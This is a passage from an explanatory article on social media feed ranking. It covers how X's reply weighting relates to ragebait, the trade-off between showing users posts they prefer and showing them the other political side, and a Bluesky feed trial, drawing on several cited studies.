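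Epstein and colleagues did not test this explanation causally, and the evidence for it is limited. They recorded 961 likes, reposts and replies from 149 people, and only 6.8% of people's actions were replies, which would be about 65. *Study Finds X Algorithm Prioritizes Ragebait That Disproportionately Impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) described the study as being about posts designed to provoke anger, but the study measured the values in posts, and a post about tradition may not provoke anyone.

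X has since changed how it treats replies. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, accepts that when people replied angrily to posts, they were shown more posts like them. He says that in July X multiplied the weight of predicted replies by 15 when the post came from a friend, and that this reduced ragebait by "an order of magnitude". In *Twitter Thoughts For You*, one user found the feed much better after a change that month. By their count, 37% of the first 300 posts came from accounts they followed, up from 27%.

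Bier gave no data, but the idea is plausible, since a reply to a friend is more likely to be part of a conversation than a fight. Facebook's experience suggests why the distinction matters. It began to give more weight to comments and reactions to bring people closer together, as Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021) point out in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*. Posts about the other political side were especially good at attracting both, so the change may have promoted hostility.

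### Pleasing users and showing them the other side

Users seem to prefer political posts from accounts they follow, and these accounts tend to share their values. The downside could be that users see less from people unlike themselves.

The evidence for this trade-off is mixed. In the 2023 trial on X by Gauthier and colleagues, the feed of followed accounts showed Democrats less content from the other side than the For You feed did. For Republicans and Independents, the feed of followed accounts was slightly less conservative than For You, so the trade-off was absent or reversed. On Facebook in 2020, a chronological feed hardly changed the balance of content between the two sides.

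News from Facebook friends was less politically segregated than news from Pages and Groups, so a feed of friends may reduce people's contact with the other side less than a feed of Pages and Groups would.

The stated-preference timeline shows a clearer trade-off, which designers can partly avoid. Suppose Ana wants to see 6 of her 20 tweets, is indifferent to 9 and doesn't want the other 5. The top ten must include the 6 she wants and any 4 of the 9. Milli and colleagues had filled the remaining places at random. When they instead favored tweets without partisan hostility, the timeline contained much less hostility and no longer increased exposure to the user's own side. Ana's list would score the same on her stated preferences, because she is indifferent to all nine tweets.

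Ranking by values could cause a similar problem. Epstein's team has built a browser extension that reranks a feed by the values its user chooses, and he told Stanford HAI that the resulting feeds might merely echo personal tastes. He suspects that many people also want to see diverse views, but he has no data on this.

In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults distinguished the posts that attract engagement from those they would put in an ideal feed. They also judged feeds as a whole, including whether the range of perspectives was balanced. Asking about one post at a time can miss preferences about the whole feed. Ana might reject each of five conservative posts and still want one or two in her feed, but a system that added up her answers would remove all five.

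A feed can also become more pleasant without choosing posts by their political side. In the Bluesky trial during the 2024 US election, one feed reduced the influence of extreme and very frequent posters. People who used this feed enjoyed Bluesky more after the election than people who used the engagement-based feed, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment* (2026). Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* explains that the feed did not try to include a range of political views. Bluesky's users lean left, so the results may not apply to a platform where both parties are well represented.
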